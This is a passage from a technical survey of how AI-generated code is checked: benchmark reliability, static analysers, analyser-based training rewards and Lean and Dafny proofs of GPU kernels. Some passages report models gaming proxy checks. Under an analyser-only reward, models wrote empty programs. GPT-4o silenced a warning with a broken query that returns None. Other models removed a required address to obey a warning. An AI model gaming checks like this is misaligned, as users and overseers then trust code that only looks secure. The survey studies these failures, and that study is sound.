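In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests that came with these fixes would run on the old code, they passed on it, so they couldn't detect whether the fix had worked. One agent's fix to the build tool Rsbuild came with a test that allowed 100 ms for a calculation that took about 0.04 ms before the fix, so the old code could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed. A useful performance test must fail on the old code and pass on the new code. In a change to the scheduling service Cal.com, an agent reported cutting a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 ms and added a test with a limit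 of 2 seconds. That test would catch a return to the old method, but not a tenfold slowdown to 700 ms.

### Efficiency benchmarks

Agents have become much better at speeding up code when that is the task. The GSO benchmark gives an agent a real project and a slow script, then times the agent's version on hidden tests. According to Epoch AI, an attempt succeeds if it achieves at least 95% of a human programmer's speed-up. In *GSO*'s first published results, the best model solved less than 5% of the 102 tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Software Engineering* now lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1% and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, and newer models may well score higher.

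These scores depend on the machine and the choice of tests. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the human programmers' improvements from three benchmarks on four types of cloud machine, three times each. They counted the tasks in which the human version beat the original every time, and those in which it also met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement:

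| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster every time | Met the benchmark's standard every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |

SWE-Perf measures speedups poorly because it times the projects' existing unit tests, most of which put little load on the code that the programmer improved. The median change in running time was 0.03%. An agent that judged its own optimisation by rerunning the project's unit tests would have the same problem.

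On 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that remained valid on every machine, at least one of ten published agent submissions matched or beat the human version, though no single agent did so on all 384. But a patch can be faster on the timed inputs without being fast on others. According to *PerfAgent* (2026), SWE-fficiency measures speed only on the script that the agent has already seen. *FormulaCode* (2026) measures speed most broadly, with about 265 performance tests per task. This makes it harder to speed up one case at the expense of the rest, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on how much time or memory the program can use.

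### Deriving a bound from the code

Static cost analysis derives such a limit from the code without running it, as a formula in the size of the input. For `unique`, *n* is the number of items, and each comparison counts as one unit of cost.

1. The loop runs once for each item, so it runs *n* times.
2. Each pass adds at most one entry to `seen`. After *i* passes, `seen` therefore has at most *i* entries.
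3. The next pass compares its item with each entry at most once, so it makes at most *i* comparisons.
4. Adding up the passes, from *i* = 0 to *i* = *n* − 1, gives the bound:

0 + 1 + 2 + ... + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

The bound holds for every list, including untested ones. Step 2 is an invariant, like those in safety proofs, and step 1 serves as a ranking function. A program with a proven bound on its steps must terminate, so cost analysis is at least as hard as proving termination. No tool can find a bound for every program that has one.

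The same reasoning shows that the web service leaks memory. Each new request adds an entry and nothing removes one, so the dictionary has *k* entries after *k* different requests, and no fixed amount of memory is enough.

The formula counts comparisons, so converting it to seconds requires further assumptions. A time bound needs a limit on the size of each item, because comparing two long documents takes longer than comparing two numbers. It also needs a worst-case time for one comparison, which is hard to establish on a modern processor because the same step can take far longer if the data isn't in fast memory.

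A correct bound can also be much too high. If the items are days of the year, `seen` never has more than 366 entries, and a million items need at most 366 million comparisons, which would take about 7 seconds. An analyser without this information would still give a bound of nearly three hours. An agent that treated the bound as a measurement would waste effort speeding up code that was already fast enough.

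Some operations are slow only occasionally. For example, a list that runs out of space may have to copy all its entries to a larger area. If the list doubles its space each time, *n* additions copy fewer than 2*n* entries in total. A simple analysis would give a much higher bound because it would assume that every addition could require a full copy. Amortised analysis finds the lower bound by spreading the work of each slow operation over the fast ones before it.

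Automatic tools for this exist, mostly for small programs and particular languages. *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis* (2026) extends amortised analysis to programs that raise exceptions, and tests it on 21 programs. *Automatic Linear Resource Bound Analysis for Rust via Prophecy Potentials* (2025) handles Rust programs, but only finds bounds that grow in proportion to the input, so it could not express the bound for `unique`. *Inferring Empirical Sound Resource Bounds via Symbolic Execution and Linear Programming* (2026) handles functional programs. Its method runs each program on symbols that stand for many inputs at once, records the costs, and solves for a formula that is never below the recorded costs. It can count any resource, not just time.

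For everyday code, Meta's static analyser Infer has a checker that estimates how a function's running time grows with the size of its input and can compare two versions of a program. An agent could use it to check whether an edit made a linear-time function quadratic.

### Runtime limits

A runtime limit guarantees a bound without any analysis by stopping a program that reaches it. The customer then gets an error instead of an answer, as with the faulty `boxes` function.

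Limiting the size of the input is often better. At the speed assumed above, `unique` takes about one second on 10,000 different items, so a service that rejects longer lists can guarantee an answer for every list it accepts. This works because the limit is easy to enforce and the formula holds for every input. A size limit would also suit ua-parser-js, which already limits the length of its other header.

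A length limit is much less useful if the work doubles with each character. In the measurements above, a limit of 20 letters would keep the check under 10 ms, but 30 letters would take almost 7 seconds, and few forms can restrict people to 20 characters. Changing the pattern is better because `^a+$` accepts exactly the same strings as `^(a+)+$` and has only one way to match them. Another option is an engine such as Google's RE2, whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text. RE2 achieves this by leaving out a few features, such as patterns that refer back to text they have already matched.

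A timeout also has to run somewhere that the slow code can't block. A Node.js server normally handles all its requests on one thread, and a regular-expression match keeps that thread busy until it finishes. One malicious request therefore delays every other user, and a timer on the same thread can't fire until the match ends. The server needs a separate thread or process that can stop the match.

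When a process reaches its memory limit, the operating system usually kills it and another program restarts it. Requests in progress fail, and the leak starts again from zero. Many teams instead restart a leaky service every night, when traffic is low. The service above would then stay below 1 GB at its usual 10 requests a second. But at 50 requests a second, it would leak 4.3 GB a day and fill its 4 GB before the next restart.

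## Static analysers as a source of feedback

Most static analysers look for mistakes in code, often security flaws, rather than limits on how much time or memory it uses. They need no test inputs, and many are fast. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo, 2026) reports scanning 1,355 Python files with two popular analysers in 77 seconds. An agent could therefore run such a tool after every edit and fix the problems the tool reports.

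### Pattern rules

The simplest analysers compare code with a list of suspicious patterns. Bandit parses a Python program into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of each statement fit together, and checks the tree for risky constructs. Semgrep supports many languages, and its rules resemble the code they match.

Suppose an agent writes a calculator with Python's `eval`, which runs any text as code:

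```python
def calculate(text):
    return eval(text)
```

If `calculate` passes its input to `eval`, `calculate("2 + 3")` correctly returns 5 and a functional test passes. But a user could also enter code that deletes files. Bandit warns about the call to `eval`, but its rule checks only for the call, so it would raise the same warning if the input always came from a trusted source.

Pattern rules work well for finding dangerous code that is present, such as `eval` or an outdated encryption method. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check often leaves no pattern to match. If a function deletes an account without checking who requested the deletion, every line may look normal.

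### Tracking untrusted data

GitHub's CodeQL stores a program in a database, including how data moves between variables, and runs queries on it. A typical security query lists sources, where untrusted data enters, and sinks, where such data could do harm. The query reports any path from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a known safeguard.

This code looks up a name that a visitor typed into a web page:

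```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

For "Ann", it finds Ann. But if the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the condition becomes true for every row, and the database returns every user. The analyser marks `name` as untrusted because it comes from a web request, then marks `query` because it contains `name`, and finally sees `query` reach the database. A safe version sends the name separately, so the database never treats it as part of the command:

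```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

The tool misses an injection if its lists don't include the project's database library, and it raises a false alarm if they don't include the function that the project uses to clean its input.

Agents can also write new queries for static analysers. *QLCoder* (2025) generates CodeQL queries from public records of known vulnerabilities. Its queries scored 0.7 on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed vulnerabilities and false alarms. CodeQL's own queries scored 0.073. The comparison favours *QLCoder* because it is given a description of the vulnerability to look for, but a project could use such queries to check that an old flaw hasn't returned.

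### Abstract interpretation

Within its stated assumptions, a sound analyser never reports that a program is free of a fault when the fault is present. One way to achieve this is abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025) uses intervals, which record the lowest and highest values each variable could have.

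Suppose `n` is a whole number from 0 to 100, and an analyser checks this code for division by zero:

```python
a = n + 1        # between 1 and 101
x = 1000 / a
b = 2 * n - 5    # between -5 and 195
y = 1000 / b
```

Zero is outside the interval for `a`, so `1000 / a` is safe for every value of `n`. The analyser has shown this without trying any of those values. The interval for `b` includes zero, so the analyser warns about `1000 / b`. This is a false alarm, because `2 * n` is even and `b` is therefore always odd. An analyser that also tracked odd and even numbers would not raise it, but would take more work to build and run, and other programs would still cause false alarms.

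This kind of analysis is well suited to finding faults such as division by zero, numeric overflow and out-of-bounds array reads. Like a termination proof, a clean result covers every input, but only for the faults that the analyser checks for.

### Missed faults and false alarms

A complete analyser never raises a false alarm. By Rice's theorem, no analyser that always finishes can be both sound and complete for the behaviour of every program. Most tools in common use are neither. Developers tend to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms, so toolmakers accept some missed faults in exchange for fewer warnings. False alarms remain because the tools have little information about what each application is supposed to do.

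*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveys 246 static security analysers from the research literature. Together they can detect 161 types of weakness, but most focus on a few well-known ones, such as injection and memory errors. The vulnerabilities they find are rarely exploitable. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that even CodeQL covers only some of the 25 weaknesses on a widely used list of the most dangerous.

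An analyser's totals can look accurate even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people check 1,080 programs written by language models. People judged 61% of the programs secure, and Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but Semgrep's verdicts matched theirs on only 65% of the programs. CodeQL's matched on 61%, the same share that a tool would get by calling every program secure.

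*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) found that CodeQL's warnings on C and C++ code were still uninformative, even though the tool had improved. CodeQL's 2021 release flagged 7% of vulnerable cases. The 2026 release flagged 21% of them, but it also flagged 21% of non-vulnerable cases. The scoring used whole changed files, so warnings about other problems in those files may have obscured a difference between vulnerable and non-vulnerable cases.

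Pourleyli and colleagues studied the opposite problem, vulnerable programs that trigger no warning. Bandit and Semgrep reported no issues in 654 of the 1,355 files. A language model flagged possible weaknesses in 235 of those, and an agent then tried to exploit them in a sandbox. It succeeded on 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654. The true share could be higher, because the agent attacked only the files that the model flagged.

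These files came from collections of deliberately risky or vulnerable code, so ordinary code is probably much safer. One adversarial collection supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses. The same model proposed and checked the weaknesses, so it may have repeated some of its mistakes.

### Semgrep warnings as a model writes

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) tests whether such imperfect warnings still help a model write secure code. The harness runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises a warning, a method called Steering deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and some advice to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt tells the model to ignore any advice that conflicts with the task. A second method, Comment, puts the warning in a code comment instead.

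These methods were compared with four others. Two versions of FDSP prompt the model to repair a finished program using a report from Bandit or Semgrep. PromSec rewrites programs to reduce Bandit's warnings but never shows the warnings to the model. Self-Refine uses no analyser and prompts the model to criticise its own work.

The experiments used DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, on three Python benchmarks:

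- **RiskyPy** has 73 tasks, chosen because analysers raise warnings about typical solutions.
- **SecEvalPlus** has 140 tasks that rarely trigger warnings.
- **BaxBench** supplied 84 web-application tasks. Its most frequent warning contradicts the instructions.

The analysers that guided the models did not decide whether the final code was secure. SecEvalPlus uses security tests, BaxBench attacks the running application, and a language model judged the code on RiskyPy. The RiskyPy results are less certain, because the judging model's verdicts matched those of two human experts on 74% and 72% of 50 programs, and the experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

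These are DeepSeek's results on RiskyPy:

| Method | Works | Works and is secure | Works and has no warnings | Output tokens, relative to no guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.3% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 1 |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 57.1% | 1.7 |
| Comment | 81.3% | 45.7% | 22.4% | 1.9 |
| FDSP with Bandit | 77.6% | 66.2% | 53.9% | 9.8 |
| FDSP with Semgrep | 71.7% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 8.5 |
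| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 26.5% | 18.3 |
| PromSec | 77.6% | 44.7% | 8.2% | 24.1 |

Steering raised the share of working, secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4%, although it also broke many programs. FDSP with Bandit did slightly better but used almost six times as many tokens as Steering. Self-Refine, which uses no analyser, did nearly as well as Steering but also used far more tokens. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving the model another pass focused on security.

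Neither Qwen model gained significantly from any method on any benchmark. The difference between DeepSeek and the Qwen models was clearest for warnings about `eval`, which usually require restructuring the code. With Steering, DeepSeek made 21 of 33 programs with these warnings secure without breaking any, while Qwen2.5-72B made 2 of 63 secure and broke 23. When a warning only required replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one, which is a small local change, each Qwen model broke only about 6% of the programs.

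On SecEvalPlus, 62% to 87% of the working programs written without guidance failed a security test, depending on the model. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of these insecure programs, so a model that fixed everything they reported would still have left more than 94% insecure.

These experiments tested models on single files, without an agent's usual tools. A stronger model that can run its code might handle the warnings better, but it would still get no warning about most of the flaws in SecEvalPlus.

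### Obedience to mistaken warnings

BaxBench tasks require the model's server to listen on the address 0.0.0.0, which lets it accept connections from other machines, because the tests connect from outside the application's container. Semgrep warns against this address because it can expose a private server to the network. Following that warning is often sensible, but here it breaks the application.

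Although the prompt included an instruction to put the task first, the models removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the warning appeared and the unguided program worked. Two of the three models removed it every time.

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that attackers could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but largely because the attacks could no longer reach the server. Anyone who measured only successful attacks would have wrongly concluded that the code had become more secure.

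An agent's own tests might miss this mistake. If the agent tests the server from inside the same container, the tests pass, and the failure appears only after deployment.

People usually ignore false alarms, which wastes some time but leaves working code alone. A model that acts on every warning can do more damage, but models don't always act on them. When Semgrep flagged requests to web addresses chosen at run time, which many RiskyPy tasks call for, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of cases.

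### Why a silent analyser is a poor measure of success

Lunghi and colleagues also measured success by counting working programs without warnings. On RiskyPy, they compared unguided code from three models with code guided by Steering, Comment and the two versions of FDSP, for 12 comparisons in total. The share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12, by 12.3 to 48.4 percentage points. The share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek, and fell in 7.

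For example, Comment raised the share of DeepSeek's working programs without warnings from 10.0% to 22.4%, while the share of working, secure programs fell from 52.5% to 45.7%. The security judge is imperfect, but its errors are unlikely to explain such a consistent gap between the two measures.

A model can silence a warning by fixing the flaw, rewriting it in a form that the analyser doesn't recognise, or breaking the feature. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, include an example in which GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table. Bandit warned that the code inserted the table's name into the query text, so GPT-4o changed it to this:

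```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

This query fails for every table, although it looks like the safe version of the user lookup above. A database accepts `?` only in place of a value, such as a person's name, not a table name. The function catches the error and returns `None` instead of crashing. A test on any real table would expose the problem.

A correct fix would check the table's name against a list of permitted tables before putting it in the query. But Bandit would probably still warn about that version, because the code still builds the query from text. An agent that aimed only to avoid warnings would therefore prefer the broken version.

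Researchers who grade code with an analyser have the same problem. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) grades code with CodeQL and describes the score as a proxy for security, not a guarantee.

### Analyser verdicts as a training reward

Training gives a model many more chances than a single task does to learn what satisfies an analyser. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, describe REAL, which rewards a model with

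*r* = *α* · *r*<sub>quality</sub> + (1 − *α*) · *r*<sub>function</sub>

Here *r*<sub>quality</sub> is 1 if an analyser finds no fault and 0 otherwise, *r*<sub>function</sub> is the share of unit tests that the program passes, and *α* sets the balance between them. A program that doesn't run receives −1. For security tasks, the analyser is a data-flow detector that Yao and colleagues built. For tasks about maintainable code, it is MyPy, which checks Python's type annotations.

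Both parts of the reward are necessary. In early experiments that rewarded only quality, the model learned to write empty programs or comments, which contain no flaws for an analyser to find. The opposite problem appeared on SafeSQL, a set of database tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Passes all unit tests | No fault found by the detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
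| Unit tests only | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| Detector only | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Both (REAL) | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on unit tests alone made the model better at the tasks, but almost all of its programs now contained an apparent injection flaw. The tests rewarded any query that returned the right rows, whether or not it was safe. The effect was much smaller on a broader set of security tasks, where the share of programs without a detected fault fell from 39.0% to 34.8%.

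REAL's security results come from the same detector that supplied the reward, so the 100% shows only that the model learned to satisfy the detector. The same problem affects Yao and colleagues' comparison with models that were rewarded using security tests instead. Those models scored lower on the detector, but they had not been trained with it. They also passed fewer ordinary unit tests, which is stronger evidence in REAL's favour.

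Le and colleagues trained models with REAL's reward and graded them with hidden tests. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the reward kept rising during training after the share of working, secure programs had begun to fall. That share ended at 38.8%, compared with 49.3% for a model trained with their own attack-based reward, FALCON. Combining the two rewards gave 57.3%, better than either alone. An analyser can therefore improve a reward even if it works poorly as the only reward. Le and colleagues did, however, have an interest in FALCON doing well.

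*SecureCodeRL* (2026) lowers a program's reward if the static analyser Bandit finds serious problems. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) rejects static analysers because they cover too few weaknesses, take too long to run on thousands of programs, and often need complete code that compiles. Its system, SecCoderX, instead uses a language model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. On four test sets, this model caught 81% of vulnerable programs on average, and 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable.

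SecCoderX's final results were measured on two outside benchmarks, not by its own reward model. The average score for working, secure code rose by about 10%, which for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model meant going from 32.5% to 35.8%. Most of the gain came from CyberSecEval, whose checker also looks for insecure patterns in the code. On CWEval, which runs the code against security tests, the Qwen model's score rose by only 1.4 percentage points, and the score of one of the two other models fell slightly. SecCoderX probably helps a little, but the evidence is weakest on the benchmark that runs the programs.

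### Repair loops

An agent can use an analyser without training by getting a report, revising the code and running the analyser again. Blyth and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for up to ten rounds on 470 Python tasks, using Bandit for security and Pylint for style and other problems. The share of programs with a security warning fell from more than 40% to about 13%.

Bandit supplied both the feedback and the final score, so the result doesn't show how many programs became secure. The share of programs that passed the functional tests rose by about 10 percentage points, but the model had seen errors from those tests too. In about 5% of rounds, the new version had more security flaws than the old one, even by Bandit's count. The loop kept a new version only if its overall score was at least as good as the old one's, a check that many agents' loops lack.

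Le and colleagues ran a similar loop with CodeQL and GPT-5.4-mini, but measured the result with hidden tests. After five rounds, the share of programs that CodeQL rated secure had risen by 5.0 percentage points, and the share that worked and passed the hidden security tests had risen by 6.7 points, or about 8 of the 119 tasks. When a language model judged the source code instead of CodeQL, the share it rated secure rose by 16 points, but the hidden tests showed no improvement.

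CodeQL's limited coverage helps explain the small gain. In a separate check on the same benchmark, it caught 34% of insecure cases and raised false alarms on 18% of secure ones. An agent revising code in response to CodeQL's feedback has no reason to fix the flaws that CodeQL misses, and may damage secure code to remove a false alarm.

Lunghi and colleagues suggest requiring a model to fix each problem or explain, from the task description, why the flagged behaviour is necessary. For the BaxBench server, one line of the instructions would be the explanation. They also recommend filtering out warnings that conflict with the task before the model sees them, because telling the model to ignore them didn't work reliably.

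An agent can often test a warning by attacking its own code. For example, if the warning is about the user lookup, the agent could enter `' OR '1'='1` and see whether the database returns every user. If the attack works, the warning is correct, and the agent can keep the attack as a test for the repaired version. A failed attack doesn't prove the warning wrong. Pourleyli and colleagues' agent used about 36,000 tokens and 33 seconds for each attempt to confirm a suspected weakness. That is too slow for every edit but practical for a few warnings before the agent submits its work.

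## Machine-checked proofs of generated code

A machine-checked proof can show that a program does what it is meant to do on every input, whereas a clean report from a static analyser is little evidence of this. Someone states precisely what the program must do, a person or an agent writes the proof, and a checker accepts it only if every step follows.

The result depends on whether the specification matches what people want and whether the checker's description of the machine matches the real one, neither of which the checker can verify.

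### What a proof establishes

This Dafny version of the repaired `boxes` function includes a specification and most of a proof:

```dafny
method Boxes(n: int) returns (count: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures n <= 2 * count <= n + 1
{
  var i := 0;
  count := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i == 2 * count && i <= n + 1
  {
    i := i + 2;
    count := count + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that limits the inputs the proof covers. The `ensures` line states the result. For n = 7, `2 * count` must be 7 or 8, so `count` must be 4.

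The invariant holds at the start, when `i` and `count` are both 0. Each pass keeps it true, because a pass starts only if `i` is at most n − 1, and adding 2 then gives at most n + 1. When the loop stops, `i` is at least n, so `2 * count` lies between n and n + 1. Dafny checks this reasoning for all n at once and proves that the loop stops.

Nobody has to trust an invariant the agent writes, because Dafny rejects the program if the invariant is wrong. But Dafny can't check whether the `ensures` line matches the user's request. If the line were `ensures 2 * count >= n`, Dafny would also accept a function that uses seven boxes for seven items.

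### A missing barrier

GPU kernels are small parallel programs that carry out the calculations in neural networks. They are a good test case because most have a short reference version in PyTorch, so researchers can compare test results with proof results for the same kernel.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, give the example of a kernel that multiplies two matrices, A and B. A language model wrote it in about 300 lines of PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA GPUs. In outline, each group of 32 threads does this:

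```text
repeat 16 times:
    copy the next slab of A and B into shared memory
    barrier
    multiply the slab and add the result to the total
    barrier        # missing in the faulty version
```

At a barrier, every thread waits until the others arrive. Without the second barrier, a fast thread can start overwriting the current slab with the next one while a slower thread is still reading it. For example, if a memory cell holds 3 in the current slab and 5 in the next, a slow thread that should multiply 3 by 2 and add 6 to its total may add 10 instead.

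The faulty kernel can pass every test because the threads on a particular GPU may always finish reading before any of them writes. PTX doesn't guarantee that order, so the kernel could fail on different hardware. A race detector might catch this fault too, since every run makes the same unordered accesses.

### How LARK proves a kernel

LARK, which appeared in November 2026, uses the proof assistant Lean. For a kernel *K* and a PyTorch specification *S*, it aims to prove this statement:

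for every input *x* and every starting state *σ* that holds *x*, *K*(*σ*) finishes without a fault and its output is *S*(*x*)

The proofs first need a model of the GPU, which people fix before LARK receives any kernel. It describes the GPU's registers and memories and defines what each operation does to them. Zhang and colleagues compared these definitions with a real GPU on random numbers and found one mistake. The model defined a fast exponential instruction as eˣ, but the instruction computes 2ˣ. The proofs therefore depend partly on tests, but these tests cover single operations and every later proof can reuse them.

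An ordinary program then translates the kernel into Lean. To guard against misreadings, a second program turns the translation back into text, which must match the original byte for byte.

Next comes the check for races. LARK divides a run into phases separated by barriers. For any two threads *u* and *v* in the same phase, with *W* for the cells a thread writes and *R* for the cells it reads, Lean must prove that

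*W*(*u*) ∩ *W*(*v*) = ∅ and *W*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅

In the correct kernel, reading one slab and copying the next happen in different phases. If the second barrier is missing, they happen in the same phase, and the check fails with a counterexample containing two threads and the cell they share.

If no two threads conflict, their order within a phase can't affect the result, so LARK's model can run them one after another, and a proof about that order covers all the others. LARK relies on established theory for this last step and doesn't prove it in Lean.

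A proof about 300 low-level instructions would be very long, so an agent first rewrites the kernel as segments and loops. Lean checks that the rewritten version always behaves like the original, so a bad rewrite only causes a failed proof.

Finally, an agent proves that the segments compute what the PyTorch version does. In the example, a suitable invariant is that after *j* slabs, the total for row *r* and column *c* is

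Σ A[*r*, *k*] · B[*k*, *c*], for *k* from 0 to 16*j* − 1

The total starts at zero, and each slab adds the next 16 products. After 16 slabs, the total includes all 256 products, as the definition of the matrix product requires. When a proof fails, the agent reads Lean's error message and tries again, much as it would after a failed test.

### Proved and rejected kernels

Zhang and colleagues tried LARK on 12 simple kernels, each in three GPU languages, and on five fused kernels, which combine several operations. A dash means they did not report a result for that combination.

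| Model writing the proofs | PTX, out of 12 | CUDA, out of 12 | HIP, out of 12 | Fused kernels in PTX, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | – | 5 |

Every proof that failed had reached its limit on attempts or spending, so an unproved kernel isn't necessarily wrong. The proofs are expensive. GLM 5.3 used about 300 million input tokens for each simple kernel it proved, and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 107 million for each fused one.

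Where NVIDIA or another vendor offered a library version, the proved PTX kernels ran about 1.5 times as fast as that version on average, though on problems that take only a few microseconds.

To look for false approvals, the researchers made 42 broken versions of proved kernels, each with one change, such as a different operator or a missing barrier. LARK rejected all 42. Lean shouldn't accept a proof of a false statement, so this mainly tests whether the model and specification are precise enough to distinguish the broken versions from the correct ones.

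LARK also verified nine of ten kernels from open-source projects that run or train language models. The proofs apply to versions that the researchers had to adapt to LARK's input format. In eight of the nine, the adaptation changed what the code does, for example by removing a step that unpacks 4-bit weights.

The tenth kernel, from the project llm.c, contains a real data race. It computes softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities. In its last pass, a thread whose position is past the end of the row reads the row's last cell instead. In the counterexample, thread 0 reads cell 50,256 while thread 80 may be writing to it.

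The first thread then discards the value it read, so the race doesn't change the output, and a test that compares outputs can't detect it. The race is harmless on the sizes tested, but LARK rejects any race. A one-line change removed the race by making each thread read only the cell it will write, and LARK then proved the kernel.

### What exact arithmetic hides

LARK's proofs assume exact arithmetic, as if a GPU could store any real number, because rounding is hard to reason about. The assumption also allows many useful optimisations that would be ruled out if the results had to match bit for bit. Fast kernels often add numbers in a different order from the reference, which can change the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

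Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, make the same assumption but need no agent to write proofs. Their tool, Volta, runs two kernels on symbols instead of numbers, which gives a formula for each output, and then checks whether the formulas are equal. For the softmax of two scores, a simple kernel and an optimised one give these formulas for the first output, where *M* is the larger score:

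e^*x*₁ / (e^*x*₁ + e^*x*₂) and e^(*x*₁ − *M*) / (e^(*x*₁ − *M*) + e^(*x*₂ − *M*))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^*M* gives the first, so the two are equal for all real numbers. But if both scores are 100, e¹⁰⁰ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the simple kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, the code for an invalid result. The optimised kernel correctly returns 0.5.

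Volta verified a heavily optimised convolution kernel and three matrix kernels written by language models, each in under three minutes. It also found races in three of the seven kernels in a widely cited NVIDIA tutorial, which relied on synchronisation behaviour that NVIDIA later dropped. Volta handles only fixed input sizes, and it compares only the first block of threads, assuming the others behave the same way.

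In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (October 2026), Browne, Lee and Salvi had language models write 30 kernels, along with Lean proofs that the kernels match PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on all 30, and for 22 it also proved memory safety and the absence of races. GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded on 18 and proved the two safety properties for 11.

Their method catches differences that don't exist in exact arithmetic. One kernel had to replace negative numbers with zero, and Claude Opus 5 implemented this by checking whether the number was less than 0. Floating-point arithmetic also has a negative zero, which isn't less than 0, so the kernel returned it unchanged where PyTorch returns positive zero. A test on negative zero could still pass, because an ordinary comparison treats the two zeros as equal. The difference rarely matters, but dividing 1 by each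 zero gives infinities with opposite signs.

Another rejection, of GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax, is less convincing. The softmax used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while the reference's maximum returns NaN. Browne and colleagues count this as a real mismatch, but a NaN in the row also makes the sum of exponentials NaN, so both versions should return NaN for the whole row. The proof can't use this fact because it treats the exponential as an unknown function.

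Treating it that way also assumes that the kernel and the reference use the same exponential, which may not be true if one runs on a GPU and the other on a CPU. The method also translates each kernel into sequential code before proving properties of its results. This translation assumes that the kernel has no races, so for kernels without a safety proof, the match with PyTorch depends on an assumption that hasn't been proved.

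### Accesses beyond allocated memory

LARK models memory as unbounded, so a kernel that writes past the end of its output array can still be proved correct. Tests can also miss out-of-bounds accesses. Driscoll and colleagues ran 64 threads that each read one element from a 48-element array. On three generations of GPU, the reads past the end returned zeros without an error, and NVIDIA's memory checker missed them.

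*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) proves that a kernel stays within its memory and has no races. An agent adds permissions to the code, and the verifier VerCors checks them. Each memory cell has one unit of permission, which can be divided among threads. A thread needs the whole unit to write to the cell but only a fraction to read it, so while one thread may write to a cell, no other thread may read or write it.

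ProofWright proved these two safety properties for 74 of 100 kernels from the first level of the benchmark KernelBench. It proved that the output was also correct for only 14 of these, all kernels in which each thread computes one output value by itself. A kernel can have both safety properties and still produce wrong output, for example by filling it with zeros.

One of the paper's examples is a kernel that passed several rounds of tests. It processes four numbers at a time and handles up to three leftover numbers separately. If the input length isn't a multiple of four, two blocks of threads may write to the same leftover cell. But in the published code, this happens only if each block has one or two threads, and the colliding threads write the same value.

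Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues (2026), in *KernelArmor*, extend VerCors to newer GPU features and warn about possible bugs when a proof fails. On the same 100 kernels, KernelArmor proved 89 safe and reported possible overflows in 10. It was much less successful on 740 newer programs, which contain 1,370 kernels:

| Programs | Proved safe | Possible bug | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (648) | 48 | 540 | 60 |
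| SOL-ExecBench (64) | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Optimised production-grade code (28) | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| All (740) | 84 (11.4%) | 582 (78.6%) | 74 (10.0%) |

More than half of the possible bugs were integer overflows. In one, the code computes `(int64_t)(b * C + c)`, which multiplies two 32-bit numbers before converting the result to 64 bits. If `b` is 65,536 and `C` is 32,768, the product is 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit number. An input that large would take more than 8 GB even with a single pixel per channel. Whether this is a bug or an unstated size limit depends on which inputs the program is supposed to accept.

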